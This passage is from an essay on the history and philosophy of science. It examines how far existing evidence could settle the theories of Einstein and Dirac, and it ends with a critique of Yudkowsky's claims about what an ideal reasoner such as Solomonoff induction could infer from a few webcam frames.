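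Einstein gave several accounts of what this meant to him:

- In a talk at a Chicago school in 1921, he said that as a student he had wondered how to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and then saw that Michelson had already tried.
- In Kyoto in 1922 he discussed the experiment again, but translators disagree about whether he said that he had known the result as a student or only what he would have concluded if he had.
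- In 1950 he told the physicist Robert Shankland that he had learned of it only after 1905. Of aberration and Fizeau's experiment he said, "They were enough."
- In 1954 he wrote that he could not remember whether he had known of it in 1905, and that it had played no decisive role.

van Dongen (2009), in *On the role of the Michelson-Morley experiment*, trusts the earlier accounts more. In September 1899 Einstein wrote to his fiancée, Mileva Marić, that he had read a review by the physicist Wilhelm Wien. It covered 13 experiments on motion through the ether, with two paragraphs on Michelson and Morley. Einstein's later memories also suited his later belief that theories come from mathematical invention more than from experiment.

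Einstein probably knew of the Michelson-Morley result, but that does not make it the origin of special relativity. *Einstein Chases a Light Beam* (2012) quotes the textbook version from Robert Millikan, a former colleague of Michelson's, who called the theory essentially "a generalization from Michelson's experiment". Holton (1998), in *The Scientific Imagination*, recalls putting this version in his own textbook before the documents persuaded him that the experiment's role was "small and indirect". Einstein first cited the experiment in 1907, as support for the principle of relativity, and *How the Michelson and Morley experiment was reinterpreted by special relativity* (2024) concludes that he could have stated both of his principles without it. Michael Nielsen's view that the experiment was not decisive for Einstein is therefore closer to the record than Tom Zahavy's view that special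 relativity was a response to the problem it posed.

Einstein did not avoid experiments on principle. Between 1899 and 1901 he thought of several ways to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. One would have used heat sensors to compare two beams of light travelling in opposite directions. His professors were sceptical, and he never built the apparatus.

### Lorentz's rival theory

Lorentz could explain Michelson and Morley's result too. In 1892 he proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). This would shorten the Earth's diameter by about 6.5 cm, and in the experiment it would exactly cancel the expected difference between the arms. As a physical reason, Lorentz suggested that the forces holding solids together might travel through the ether as electric forces do, in which case motion through the ether would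 change them.

By 1904 Lorentz had extended the theory to motion at any speed below that of light, and in 1905 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré corrected the remaining errors. Their equations for converting one observer's measurements of space and time into another's were the same as Einstein's, which he reached separately. *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, from The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, includes Einstein's statement that in 1905 he knew Lorentz's 1895 book but not Lorentz's later work.

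In the completed version of Lorentz's theory, the ether exists and there is one true time, but moving rods shrink and moving clocks slow down by exactly the amounts that make both undetectable. The theory shares its equations with Einstein's, so no measurement can distinguish the two. In 1906 the German physicist Walter Kaufmann reported that fast electrons did not behave as these equations predicted, and he counted this against both Lorentz and Einstein. Einstein was not persuaded, partly because the rival theories that fitted Kaufmann's data explained much less. Later measurements supported the equations, and therefore both theories equally.

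Physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory because he derived from two general principles what Lorentz had to assume about the forces inside matter. By 1905 the existing evidence justified the equations fairly well, but neither that evidence nor any new experiment testing them could rule out an undetectable ether.

### Falling bodies and the equivalence principle

Special relativity conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, the Sun's pull on a planet depends on where the Sun is at that moment, but in special relativity, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which events happen at the same moment. Einstein sought a new theory because of this conflict between two successful theories, rather than because of an observation that Newton's theory couldn't explain.

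Einstein had his main idea for general relativity in 1907. Someone falling freely from a roof does not feel their own weight, and anything they let go of floats beside them, because all bodies fall equally fast. People in a closed rocket accelerating through empty space would feel pressed to the floor just as they would on Earth. Einstein proposed that no experiment in a small enough space can distinguish gravity from acceleration. Physicists call this the equivalence principle.

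The principle could be true only if everything falls at the same rate. Newton had checked this with pendulums to about one part in a thousand. In 1889 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös tested it more precisely by hanging a beam from a thin wire, with a different material at each end. Gravity pulls on each weight in proportion to its gravitational mass, while the Earth's rotation throws it outward in proportion to its inertial mass, or resistance to acceleration. If the ratio of the two masses differed between materials, the beam would turn. Eötvös found no difference to within one part in 20 million.

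Einstein later recalled that he had been confident that all bodies fall with the same acceleration before he learned of Eötvös's results, which he first cited in 1913. Popular accounts sometimes suggest instead that he started from this measurement. Everyday knowledge of falling bodies was enough for him to propose the principle, and Eötvös's experiment helped to justify it.

### The wrong prediction of 1911

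The equivalence principle implies that gravity bends light. If a ray of light crosses an accelerating rocket, the floor rises to meet it, so to the people inside the ray seems to curve downwards. The same must happen where there is gravity. In 1911 Einstein calculated how far a ray that just grazes the Sun should bend:

deflection = 2*GM*/(*c*²*R*)

*G* is Newton's gravitational constant, and *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius. Einstein's figure was 0.83 arcseconds, and better values for the constants give 0.87. His reasoning was sound as far as it went, but it gave only half the correct answer. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* explains that Einstein had not yet realised that the Sun also curves the space around it, which bends the ray by the same amount again. He could not have learned this from the rocket, because the principle applies only to regions too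 small for the curvature to show. The German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar value in 1804, using only Newton's physics.

Einstein encouraged astronomers to look for the effect during a total eclipse, when stars near the Sun become visible. Bad weather ruined an attempt in 1912, and another failed in 1914 largely because the First World War broke out. The failures were lucky for Einstein, because a good measurement would have given about twice the deflection he was predicting, and astronomers would have had reason to think him wrong.

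### The draft theory of 1913

In 1912 Einstein decided that gravity was a curvature of space and time, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, showed him the geometry he needed to describe it. Newton's theory describes gravity with one number at each point in space, the gravitational potential. The new theory needed ten, which together determine distances and times near that point. Einstein had to find equations for how matter fixes these ten numbers.

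His notebook from that winter contains equations very close to the final ones. He rejected them, mainly because he wrongly believed that they would not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a draft theory with different equations, which kept the same form only in certain coordinate systems. Einstein had wanted equations that kept the same form in all coordinate systems, but he then argued, also wrongly, that no acceptable theory could have them.

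He and another friend, Michele Besso, used the draft theory to calculate the motion of Mercury. By then astronomers had raised Le Verrier's figure for the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit from 38 arcseconds per century to about 43. The draft theory gave 18. Einstein did not publish this result, and he kept the theory for two more years.

Einstein told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion, and in 1913 he tested his draft theory against it. The theory was off by 25 arcseconds per century, but he did not give it up, and he could not tell from the error which equation was wrong. In the autumn of 1915 he found that the draft equations did not treat rotation as he had thought, and that his argument for their uniqueness was faulty. By his own account, he abandoned the equations because of these problems and the failure with Mercury. Eliezer Yudkowsky's account, in which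 Einstein used Mercury only as a check at the end, is therefore not quite right.

Einstein went back to the kind of equations he had rejected, and he presented four papers in four weeks. The final equations, of 25 November 1915, are in modern notation:

*R*μν − ½*Rg*μν = (8π*G*/*c*⁴)*T*μν

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the energy and momentum of the matter present. The ten numbers are the components of *g*μν.

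### Forty-three arcseconds

Einstein had presented his calculation for Mercury a week earlier, on 18 November. He was still using slightly different equations, but the two versions are identical in empty space, so the result stood. For each orbit, the point closest to the Sun moves forward by an extra angle of:

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

*M* is the Sun's mass again, *a* is Mercury's average distance from the Sun and *e* is the eccentricity of its orbit. The calculation goes as follows:

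1. For the Sun, *GM*/*c*² is 1.477 km, and multiplying by 6π gives 27.8 km.
2. For Mercury, *a* is 57.9 million km and *e* is 0.206, so *a*(1 − *e*²) is 55.5 million km.
3. Dividing the first result by the second gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit.
4. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 ≈ 43 arcseconds.

*The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) gives the observed value at the time as 45 ± 5. Einstein had no quantity he could adjust to improve the match, whereas Le Verrier could adjust Vulcan's mass and distance. Philosophers disagree about how much support a theory gains by explaining an already known anomaly, but general relativity could at least have failed this test, as the draft theory had.

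Mercury's orbit also counted against a serious rival to Einstein's theory. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a simpler theory that was consistent with special relativity and in which all bodies fall equally, but it made Mercury's orbit turn about 7 arcseconds per century in the wrong direction. Equal fall and special relativity were therefore not enough to single out Einstein's theory, and the old observations of Mercury provided much of the evidence for choosing it over Nordström's.

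Einstein's new theory also doubled his prediction for light passing the Sun, to 4*GM*/(*c*²*R*), or 1.75 arcseconds.

### The eclipse of 1919

Britain's Astronomer Royal, Frank Dyson, noticed that the eclipse of 29 May 1919 would be unusually suitable for measuring this deflection, because the Sun would be in front of the Hyades, a cluster of bright stars. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, set out three possibilities. Starlight grazing the Sun might not bend at all, might bend by 0.87 arcseconds, which they called the Newtonian value, or might bend by 1.75 arcseconds.

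Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil. Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham took one to Principe, an island off West Africa. Each team photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun and compared the plates with photographs of the same stars at night. The table gives the deflection at the Sun's edge, in arcseconds, with errors as standard deviations. The last column gives the results that staff of the Royal Greenwich Observatory published in 1979 after remeasuring the surviving Sobral plates.

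| Telescope | Plates used in 1919 | 1919 result | 1979 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Principe, astrographic | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | plates lost |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 0.93, or 1.52 on another assumption | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The best results came from the 4-inch telescope, which the Sobral team had brought as an extra. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody calculate that its value is 1.3 standard deviations above Einstein's prediction, an ordinary amount of error, and more than 6 above the Newtonian one. Clouds spoiled most of Eddington's plates at Principe, and his result alone could not firmly exclude the Newtonian value. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) therefore argues that the test depended entirely on the Sobral results.

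The larger telescope at Sobral, an astrograph for photographing wide areas of sky, gave the result that disagreed. It went out of focus during the eclipse, probably because the Sun heated its mirror, and was back in focus by the evening. A change of focus can magnify the whole picture slightly, which moves the stars outward much as the bending of light does. Magnification moves the stars farthest from the Sun the most, while gravity moves the nearest ones the most, but the two effects are hard to separate on poor images. The deflection was 0.93 arcseconds if the change of focus had altered the scale, and 1.52 arcseconds if it had only blurred the stars. The British astronomers published both figures and left this telescope out of their conclusion.

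In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that these plates deserved about as much weight as those from Principe, and that Eddington had been biased. Eddington certainly hoped Einstein was right. The philosopher Michael Strevens makes a similar case in *The Knowledge Machine*. He objects that Eddington could explain why the images were blurred but not why the blurring should have favoured Newton.

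The historian Daniel Kennefick, in *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), shows from letters and worksheets that it was Dyson who rejected the plates, and Dyson had doubted Einstein's theory. Dyson's first draft averaged the results from the two Sobral telescopes to get 1.83 arcseconds, close to the prediction. Eddington objected, partly because "it makes the mean come so near the truth". Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody add that Earman and Glymour made a statistical mistake by treating the scatter among the Sobral plates, 0.48 arcseconds, as the full uncertainty and comparing it with a figure for Principe that also allowed for faults in the equipment. The equivalent scatter at Principe was 0.22 arcseconds.

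Strevens's objection can also be answered. A wrongly estimated change of scale would lower the measured deflection, and the 1.52 figure shows by how much. The astronomers could not prove in 1919 that this had happened, so they were right not to count the plates as evidence for either side. The new measurements later agreed with the higher figure.

The eclipse results therefore gave good evidence against the Newtonian value and reasonable support for Einstein's, though they were too rough to test his theory closely. Dyson still wanted the observations repeated, and the results from the 1922 eclipse in Australia satisfied him. Einstein's third prediction, that gravity shifts light towards the red, was in doubt in 1919 because the American astronomer Charles St. John had looked for the shift in sunlight and not found it. It was not clearly confirmed until the 1960s.

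### The unified field theory

From the mid-1920s until his death in 1955, Einstein tried to find a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism. He hoped it would also explain particles such as the electron and replace quantum mechanics, which he thought incomplete. He tried adding a fifth dimension, and he tried giving *g*μν sixteen independent components instead of ten, so that the extra six could represent the electromagnetic field. In 1928 he began work on a geometry called distant parallelism, which he later abandoned. None of these theories led to a successful new prediction.

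Einstein's way of working had changed. Van Dongen says the programme had almost no contact with experiment, and notes that by 1938 Einstein was calling himself a "believing rationalist" who looked for truth in mathematical simplicity. Einstein thought he had found general relativity this way, but his memory seems to have been selective, as it was about Michelson and Morley. Mathematics had been essential in 1915, but he had also required his equations to agree with the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, with the conservation of energy and with Newton's law for weak gravity, and he could check them against Mercury's orbit.

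Einstein had no comparable facts to guide his search for a unified theory. He could treat gravity as a property of space and time because all bodies fall equally under it. Electric forces accelerate bodies differently depending on their charge and mass, so he had no similar clue for electromagnetism. He had little besides elegance to help him choose between possible geometries, and he could always find another to try.

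He also lacked some of the necessary evidence and made little use of what became available. When he began, nobody knew of the neutron or had identified the strong and weak nuclear forces, and he largely ignored both forces after physicists discovered them. In the 1960s, theorists unified electromagnetism with the weak force, relying on decades of measurements of radioactive decay and of particles from accelerators.

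## How did Dirac's equation lead to the positron?

Paul Dirac found his equation for the electron the same way Einstein found both of his theories, by working on a conflict between older theories that were successful separately. By the late 1920s quantum mechanics explained a great deal about atoms, but physicists had no satisfactory way of combining it with special relativity. Dirac managed this for the electron in 1928. His equation accounted for known properties of the electron, but half of its solutions seemed to make no physical sense. In 1931 he interpreted them as a sign of a new particle, and the next year an experimenter who was not looking for that particle photographed its track.

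### The problem of 1928

Atoms give off light at particular wavelengths, which show what energies their electrons can have. Spectroscopists had found twice as many electron states as quantum mechanics predicted. Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck explained the doubling by proposing that every electron spins and acts as a tiny magnet, with values for both properties that fit the spectra. Dirac (1928), in *The Quantum Theory of the Electron*, asked why the electron should have these properties instead of being just a point charge. He hoped to show that the doubling followed from relativity.

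In special relativity, a particle's energy *E* depends on its momentum *p* and mass *m*:

*E*² = *p*²*c*² + *m*²*c*⁴

Oskar Klein and Walter Gordon had already turned this formula directly into a quantum equation, but their equation contained the square of the energy. In quantum mechanics, energy corresponds to a rate of change over time. With *E*² in the equation, knowing an electron's wave function (which gives the probabilities of measurement results) at one moment is not enough to calculate it later. Dirac therefore wanted an equation with plain *E*. Relativity treats space and time alike, so the three components of momentum could not be squared either. In modern notation, he needed:

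*E* = *c*(α₁*p*₁ + α₂*p*₂ + α₃*p*₃) + β*mc*²

Squaring the right-hand side has to give back *p*²*c*² + *m*²*c*⁴. Each coefficient must therefore square to 1, and the cross terms must cancel, for example α₁α₂ + α₂α₁ = 0. Ordinary numbers can't meet both conditions, because the sum is then 2α₁α₂, which can't be zero if both squares are 1. Matrices, which are grids of numbers, can meet them because multiplying two matrices in the opposite order can give a different result. Wolfgang Pauli had already described spin with three two-by-two matrices. Dirac needed four matrices, and no suitable fourth two-by-two matrix exists, so he used four-by-four matrices. The electron's wave function then had four components.

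Electron spin follows from this equation. When an electron moves around a nucleus, its orbital angular momentum is not constant, but its total angular momentum is constant if the electron also has a spin of ½ħ, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The equation also implies that the electron behaves in a magnetic field like a magnet of strength *e*ħ/2*mc*, where *e* is the size of its charge. This is the value Goudsmit and Uhlenbeck had assumed, and twice what classical physics gives for a charge with that much angular momentum.

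Dirac was accommodating known facts, but he had no adjustable numbers to improve the fit. Existing spectra therefore strongly supported his equation.

### Energies below zero

The trouble comes from taking a square root:

*E* = ±√(*p*²*c*² + *m*²*c*⁴)

For an electron at rest, *E* is either +0.511 or −0.511 million electronvolts (MeV), and no state lies between these values. In classical physics the negative energies can be ignored, because energy changes smoothly and a particle that starts above the gap can never cross it. In quantum mechanics an electron can jump across the gap. It could then keep falling to lower energies, giving off radiation.

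Dirac noted in 1928 that such a jump would look like an electron suddenly changing its charge from negative to positive, which nobody had observed. He left this problem unsolved and called his theory an approximation.

Physicists could not delete the negative-energy states, because the accepted formula for how electrons scatter gamma rays relied on them (Cretu, 2019, *Diagnosing Disagreements*). Niels Bohr suggested to Dirac that the difficulty might mean giving up the conservation of energy, as Bohr was already considering for radioactive decay. Dirac replied that he would rather give up the idea that matter consists of separate atoms and electrons.

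### The filled sea and the proton

Dirac's solution used Pauli's exclusion principle, which allows no more than one electron in each state. If electrons already occupy nearly all the negative-energy states, an ordinary electron has almost no state to fall into. Dirac assumed that this "sea" of electrons is undetectable because it is uniform, and that only departures from uniformity can be detected.

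An empty state in the sea would be such a departure. Removing an electron with charge −*e* and energy −1 MeV leaves the sea with charge +*e* and energy +1 MeV relative to its full state. The hole would therefore behave like a particle with positive charge and positive energy.

In 1930 Dirac proposed that the holes were protons, the only positive particles then thought to be elementary. The German mathematician Hermann Weyl had made a similar guess in 1929, according to *An unknown story* (2007). The idea would have reduced all matter to one kind of particle, but a proton weighs about 1,836 times as much as an electron. Dirac hoped the theory could somehow allow for the difference.

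Within weeks, Oppenheimer raised several objections in *On the Theory of Electrons and Protons* (1930). Under Dirac's theory, electrons and protons should scatter soft light equally strongly, but the established formula made the proton's scattering weaker by the square of the mass ratio, a factor of more than three million. An electron could also drop into a hole, destroying both and leaving only radiation. In *Two Notes on the Probability of Radiative Transitions* (1930), Oppenheimer calculated that ordinary matter would then last about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Dirac and the Russian physicist Igor Tamm also calculated an annihilation rate that was far too high. Weyl then proved that a hole must have the same mass as an electron, which also ruled out his own earlier guess.

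Oppenheimer proposed that protons were separate particles and that all the negative-energy states were full. This removed the objections but left no holes. Dirac (1931), in *Quantised Singularities in the Electromagnetic Field*, accepted that these states were full and asked what a hole would be if someone made one. He concluded that it would be "a new kind of particle, unknown to experimental physics", with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. He called it an anti-electron, and added that the proton presumably had an anti-proton.

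Nobody needed a new experiment to correct the proton error. Before Dirac made the proposal, physicists already knew the proton's mass, how charged particles scatter light and that matter lasts, all of which counted against it. The correction is a clearer case of reasoning from existing evidence than the discovery of the positron as a whole.

Dirac gave experimenters little help in finding the particle. He thought they would not find anti-electrons in nature, because each would soon meet an electron and vanish. Two gamma rays of at least half a million electronvolts each could collide and create an electron and an anti-electron, but he calculated that the gamma rays then available were much too weak for this to happen often enough to notice.

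### Anderson's photographs

Carl Anderson was studying cosmic rays, the radiation that reaches the Earth from space, under Robert Millikan at the California Institute of Technology. He used a cloud chamber, in which a charged particle leaves a trail of droplets. A magnetic field bent the paths of positive and negative particles in opposite directions. But a positive particle moving down leaves the same curve as a negative particle moving up, so he had to know each particle's direction to determine its charge.

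About half the tracks seemed to be positive. Millikan insisted that cosmic-ray particles travel downwards, which would make these protons. Anderson thought many of the tracks were too thin for protons and suspected they were electrons moving upwards. A lead plate across the chamber could show which way a particle was moving, because the particle loses energy in the lead and curves more sharply afterwards.

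On 2 August 1932 Anderson photographed a particle that had entered the plate from below with an energy of 63 MeV and left it with 23 MeV. Its upward direction and the curve of its track showed that it was positive. In *The Positive Electron*, Anderson (1933) explained that it could not be a proton, because a proton with that curvature would have stopped after about 5 millimetres of air, and this track was more than 5 centimetres long. He found 15 such particles in 1,300 photographs and named them positrons. He could say only that their mass was less than 20 times the electron's, and he thought that cosmic rays had knocked them out of atomic nuclei.

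In a later account, *Unraveling the Particle Content of Cosmic Rays*, Anderson called the discovery "wholly accidental" and said he had known of Dirac's theory but it had played no part. He also recalled inserting the plate to settle the argument about direction. In *An uninvited guest*, Leone and Robotti (2012) question his stated reason for inserting the plate. In a June 1932 paper, Anderson said he planned to use lead plates to study how cosmic rays scatter, and expected to determine the particles' direction from the thickness of their trails. That paper is better evidence of his plans than his later recollection, and it makes the discovery look even more accidental.

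### Blackett, Occhialini and the tracks others had missed

At Cambridge, Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini had built a cloud chamber that took a photograph only when Geiger counters above and below it fired together. About three-quarters of their early photographs showed cosmic-ray tracks, compared with about 2 percent using the usual method. By late autumn 1932 they had about 700 photographs, including some of showers of particles spreading out from one place. The spreading showed which way the particles were moving, and about half were positive. In February 1933 Blackett and Occhialini reported 14 tracks that were almost certainly positive electrons, and identified the particle with Dirac's anti-electron.

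They were not looking for the particle either. In *New Light on the Atom*, Cockcroft (1933) wrote in The Spectator that month that it had come out of research with "quite different aims".

Blackett and Occhialini also realised that Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie had probably seen positrons in Paris. In April 1932, while studying the radiation from a polonium-beryllium source, the couple had reported tracks that looked like those of electrons but curved the wrong way. Positrons moving away from the source had made the tracks, but the couple attributed them to electrons moving towards it, and sent Bohr a photograph. Bohr suggested that electrons were bouncing off the chamber walls or curling back in the magnetic field.

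Dirac's paper had been in print for months by then, so anyone who read both reports could have connected them, but nobody did for about ten months. Teams in Berlin and Cambridge then repeated the Paris experiment in March 1933 and confirmed that the particles were positive. Joliot and Curie worked out that a single gamma ray passing near a heavy nucleus can turn into an electron and a positron. This is much easier to arrange than the collision of two gamma rays that Dirac had considered.

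Anderson, too, had missed positrons, because he had read his earlier positive tracks as protons. *Cosmic-Ray Positive and Negative Electrons* (1933) reports his finding that the great majority of the positive particles in cosmic rays were positrons.

### The magnetic monopole

Dirac began the 1931 paper by recommending that physicists extend the mathematics of their theories as far as they could, and then look for something in the world that matched the new parts. His first example was the anti-electron. His second, and the main subject of the paper, was the magnetic monopole, a north or south magnetic pole on its own. Cutting a bar magnet in half only makes two smaller magnets with two poles each, and nobody had ever found a separate pole.

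Dirac's argument concerned the phase of an electron's wave function, which marks how far the wave is through its cycle. Following the wave round a closed loop in a magnetic field changes the phase in proportion to the magnetic flux through the loop. A monopole of strength *g* sends out a total flux of 4π*g*. The phase is consistent only if this flux corresponds to a whole number *n* of complete cycles:

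4π*eg*/ħ*c* = 2π*n*, or *eg* = *n*ħ*c*/2

If even one magnetic monopole exists, every electric charge must be a multiple of a smallest unit. Physicists knew that charge comes in such units but could not explain why. The formula also makes the weakest monopole about 68.5 times as strong as the electron's charge. Two opposite monopoles would attract each other nearly 4,700 times as strongly as an electron and a proton, and Dirac suggested that this might be why nobody had separated them. He wrote that "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of it".

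Eddington (1931), in *Referee's report by Arthur Stanley Eddington*, recommended publishing the paper, although he thought the new part, on the monopole, was unlikely to lead anywhere. No experiment has yet confirmed that monopoles exist. Mitsou (2026), in *Magnetic monopoles*, reviews searches in seawater, Moon rocks and 460-million-year-old mica, where a passing monopole should have left a trail of damage. On 14 February 1982 a superconducting loop at Stanford University recorded one jump in current of the size expected from a monopole, but improved detectors did not confirm it. The MACRO experiment in Italy set one of the best limits on heavy monopoles from space, at most about two a year crossing an area the size of a football pitch.

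The MoEDAL detector at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was built mainly to look for monopoles. *MoEDAL-MAPP* (Ellis, Mavromatos and colleagues, 2026) reports no detections as of October 2026, only limits. Theories from the 1970s that unify the forces of nature predict monopoles at least a million billion times heavier than a proton, too heavy for any foreseeable accelerator to make.

Dirac had a better case for the anti-electron than for the monopole, and physicists could have seen this in 1931. The negative-energy states were already in a successful equation and needed an explanation, whereas quantum mechanics allows monopoles but does not require them. The anti-electron also had to have the electron's mass, so Dirac could say how much energy it would take to make one. His theory puts no limit on a monopole's mass, and a failed search can always mean that monopoles are too heavy or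 too rare to detect.

### What physicists believed before they saw the particle

Physicists admired Dirac's equation, but few believed in the anti-electron. Blackett later said that "nobody took Dirac's theory seriously". According to *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century*, Pauli wrote an article before the positron was discovered, objecting that anti-electrons would imply anti-protons as well. Dirac had drawn the same conclusion, but Pauli counted it against the theory.

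Some physicists stayed doubtful even after the photographs. In March 1933, according to Pauli, Bohr dismissed Blackett's pictures as "pathological". Pauli told Dirac in May that he would not believe in holes even if the anti-electron existed, and for a while he favoured a positive electron with a different spin, which would have contradicted Dirac's theory. At the Solvay conference in Brussels that October, both men were still pressing Blackett to say what his results showed without relying on Dirac's theory. Ernest Rutherford, who ran the Cambridge laboratory, said at the conference that he would have preferred the theory to come after the facts.

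Cretu argues that Bohr and Pauli had reasons beyond stubbornness for doubting the anti-electron. Bohr was willing to give up the conservation of energy, and Pauli had proposed a new particle, the neutrino, but neither could see how the anti-electron would help with the problems of the atomic nucleus that concerned them most. Pauli also disliked having to subtract the infinite charge of the sea, and he thought that any difference between positive and negative charge belonged in the laws of nature, not in how the world started out.

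Modern quantum field theory keeps Dirac's equation and the positron but does not require a sea of negative-energy electrons. Dirac therefore predicted a real particle from a picture that physicists later gave up, much as Kepler reached the ellipse with the help of a wrong theory of magnetism.

If nobody had seen a positron, most physicists would probably have kept using the equation for spectra and treated its negative energies as a defect. The existing evidence was enough to propose the particle in 1931, but it convinced hardly anyone except perhaps Dirac. Other physicists might have accepted the particle later, because by 1934 Pauli and Victor Weisskopf had a theory of spinless particles that included antiparticles without a Dirac sea. But three laboratories photographed positrons in 1932 without trying to, so the particle was unlikely to stay undetected for long.

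The photographs of the positron changed how physicists viewed the antiproton. Dirac had predicted it in the same paragraphs as the anti-electron, and Pauli had used it as a reason for doubt. Once physicists had found the positron, the antiproton became the next antiparticle to look for, according to CERN's *Results confirmed*, although they did not find it for another 22 years.

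## How much theory can a fixed body of observations settle?

Several of the scientists in these cases could have gone further with the evidence they had. Kepler could have proposed his third law 22 years earlier, and for ten months nobody connected the odd tracks in Paris with Dirac's anti-electron. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this idea about as far as it can go in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that also makes an argument. In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a detailed reply disputing Yudkowsky's claim about what a perfect reasoner could learn from a few pictures of a falling apple.

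### The message from the stars

In Yudkowsky's story, people have an average IQ of 140 and the stars begin to flicker, timed so that once a second people on Earth see one star become 256 times brighter or dimmer. Over a month and a half, the changes add up to about 4.2 million bits (0s or 1s). Researchers find that the bits form a grid, something like a picture. After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is the output of a cellular automaton, a program that updates a grid of cells by simple rules.

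A second grid arrives ten years later. It fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like the automaton theories' predictions. Physicists have to revise their laws of motion after the third grid, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. The humans represent an AI, and the slow, rather dim aliens sending the message represent us.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it would perhaps still favor Newton's mechanics. He adds that it might even guess the theory from one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

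The story gives less support to pure thought than Yudkowsky suggests. A planet of brilliant people studied the first grid for ten years without choosing between the two theories, and the first 128 bits of the second grid decided between them. Yudkowsky could reply that ideal reasoners would have done better, since he says these people come nowhere near the theoretical limit.

### What one more bit can do

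Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every remaining hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a total probability of *p*. A 1 arrives with probability *p* and eliminates the other 1 − *p*. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − *p* and eliminates *p*. The expected loss is:

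*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The expected loss of probability is largest when *p* is ½, where it equals ½. A surprising bit can eliminate much more. If *p* is 0.99 and a 0 arrives, it eliminates 99 percent of the probability, but that happens only one time in a hundred, so the expected loss is about 2 percent.

Thirty bits could at best pick out one theory from a billion equally likely ones. An uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels has over 7 million bits, so this limit alone does not rule out Yudkowsky's claim.

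But most of those bits repeat one another, and a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. Bits also carry no information about a quantity if they would be equally likely whatever its value. For example, titotal points out that a 400-megapixel camera is little better than a toy one in a dark room with the lens cap on. Yudkowsky describes the condition as zero correlation, but strictly it is statistical independence, because two quantities can have zero correlation and still depend on each other.

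### The ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It is a method for predicting the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, and it works roughly like this:

1. List every possible computer program that prints such strings.
2. Give a program that is *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra bit halves its weight.
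3. Cross out the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Let the remaining programs vote on the next digit according to their weights.

For example, after 01010101, a short program that prints "01" for ever gets more weight than a longer one that prints those eight digits and then switches to something else. The list includes any theory precise enough to program. But to predict what a webcam records, a program needs a description of the camera and the scene as well as the laws of physics.

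Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that Solomonoff induction deals with several old puzzles about how evidence supports general rules. Sterkenburg sets out a mathematical guarantee for the method in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). Each prediction has a loss of −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the digit that came next. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the total loss of the method's combined predictions never exceeds that hypothesis's own total by more than *n*, however long the string.

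Nobody can run the method, because some programs go on forever without printing another digit, and no general procedure can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Sterkenburg also gives a simple proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computer program could do the same job of learning every computable pattern, however fast the computer. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a string by writing down, at each step, whichever digit the predictor gives the lower probability. A computer can generate this string, yet the predictor never learns it.

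The weights also depend on the programming language. General relativity might need fewer bits than Newton's theory in one language and more in another. Proponents reply that a program for translating between two languages has a fixed length, which matters less as the data grow. But Sterkenburg points out that for any particular string, two languages can disagree by any amount. With only three frames of an apple, the choice of language could decide whether Newton's theory or Einstein's gets more weight.

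Sterkenburg adds that any prediction method a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of language. So if we know only that an AI approximates Solomonoff's method, we can predict little about what it would infer. Yudkowsky is still right that the theoretical limit could be far above human performance, but we can't work out from that limit how close a real machine could come.

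### What a webcam can measure

titotal grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot very quickly. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the way its markings move could reveal a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could reveal that the apple is accelerating. If the apple is at heights *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ in frames a time *t* apart, its average acceleration is:

(*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁) / *t*²

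Three frames give only one value for the acceleration, so they cannot show whether it is constant. A few more frames could, but each frame after that adds less and less.

It is much harder to learn why the apple accelerates. In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, yet two apples falling side by side do not visibly move together. titotal works out how strongly they should attract. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart in empty space, the force is:

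*F* = *Gm*²/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

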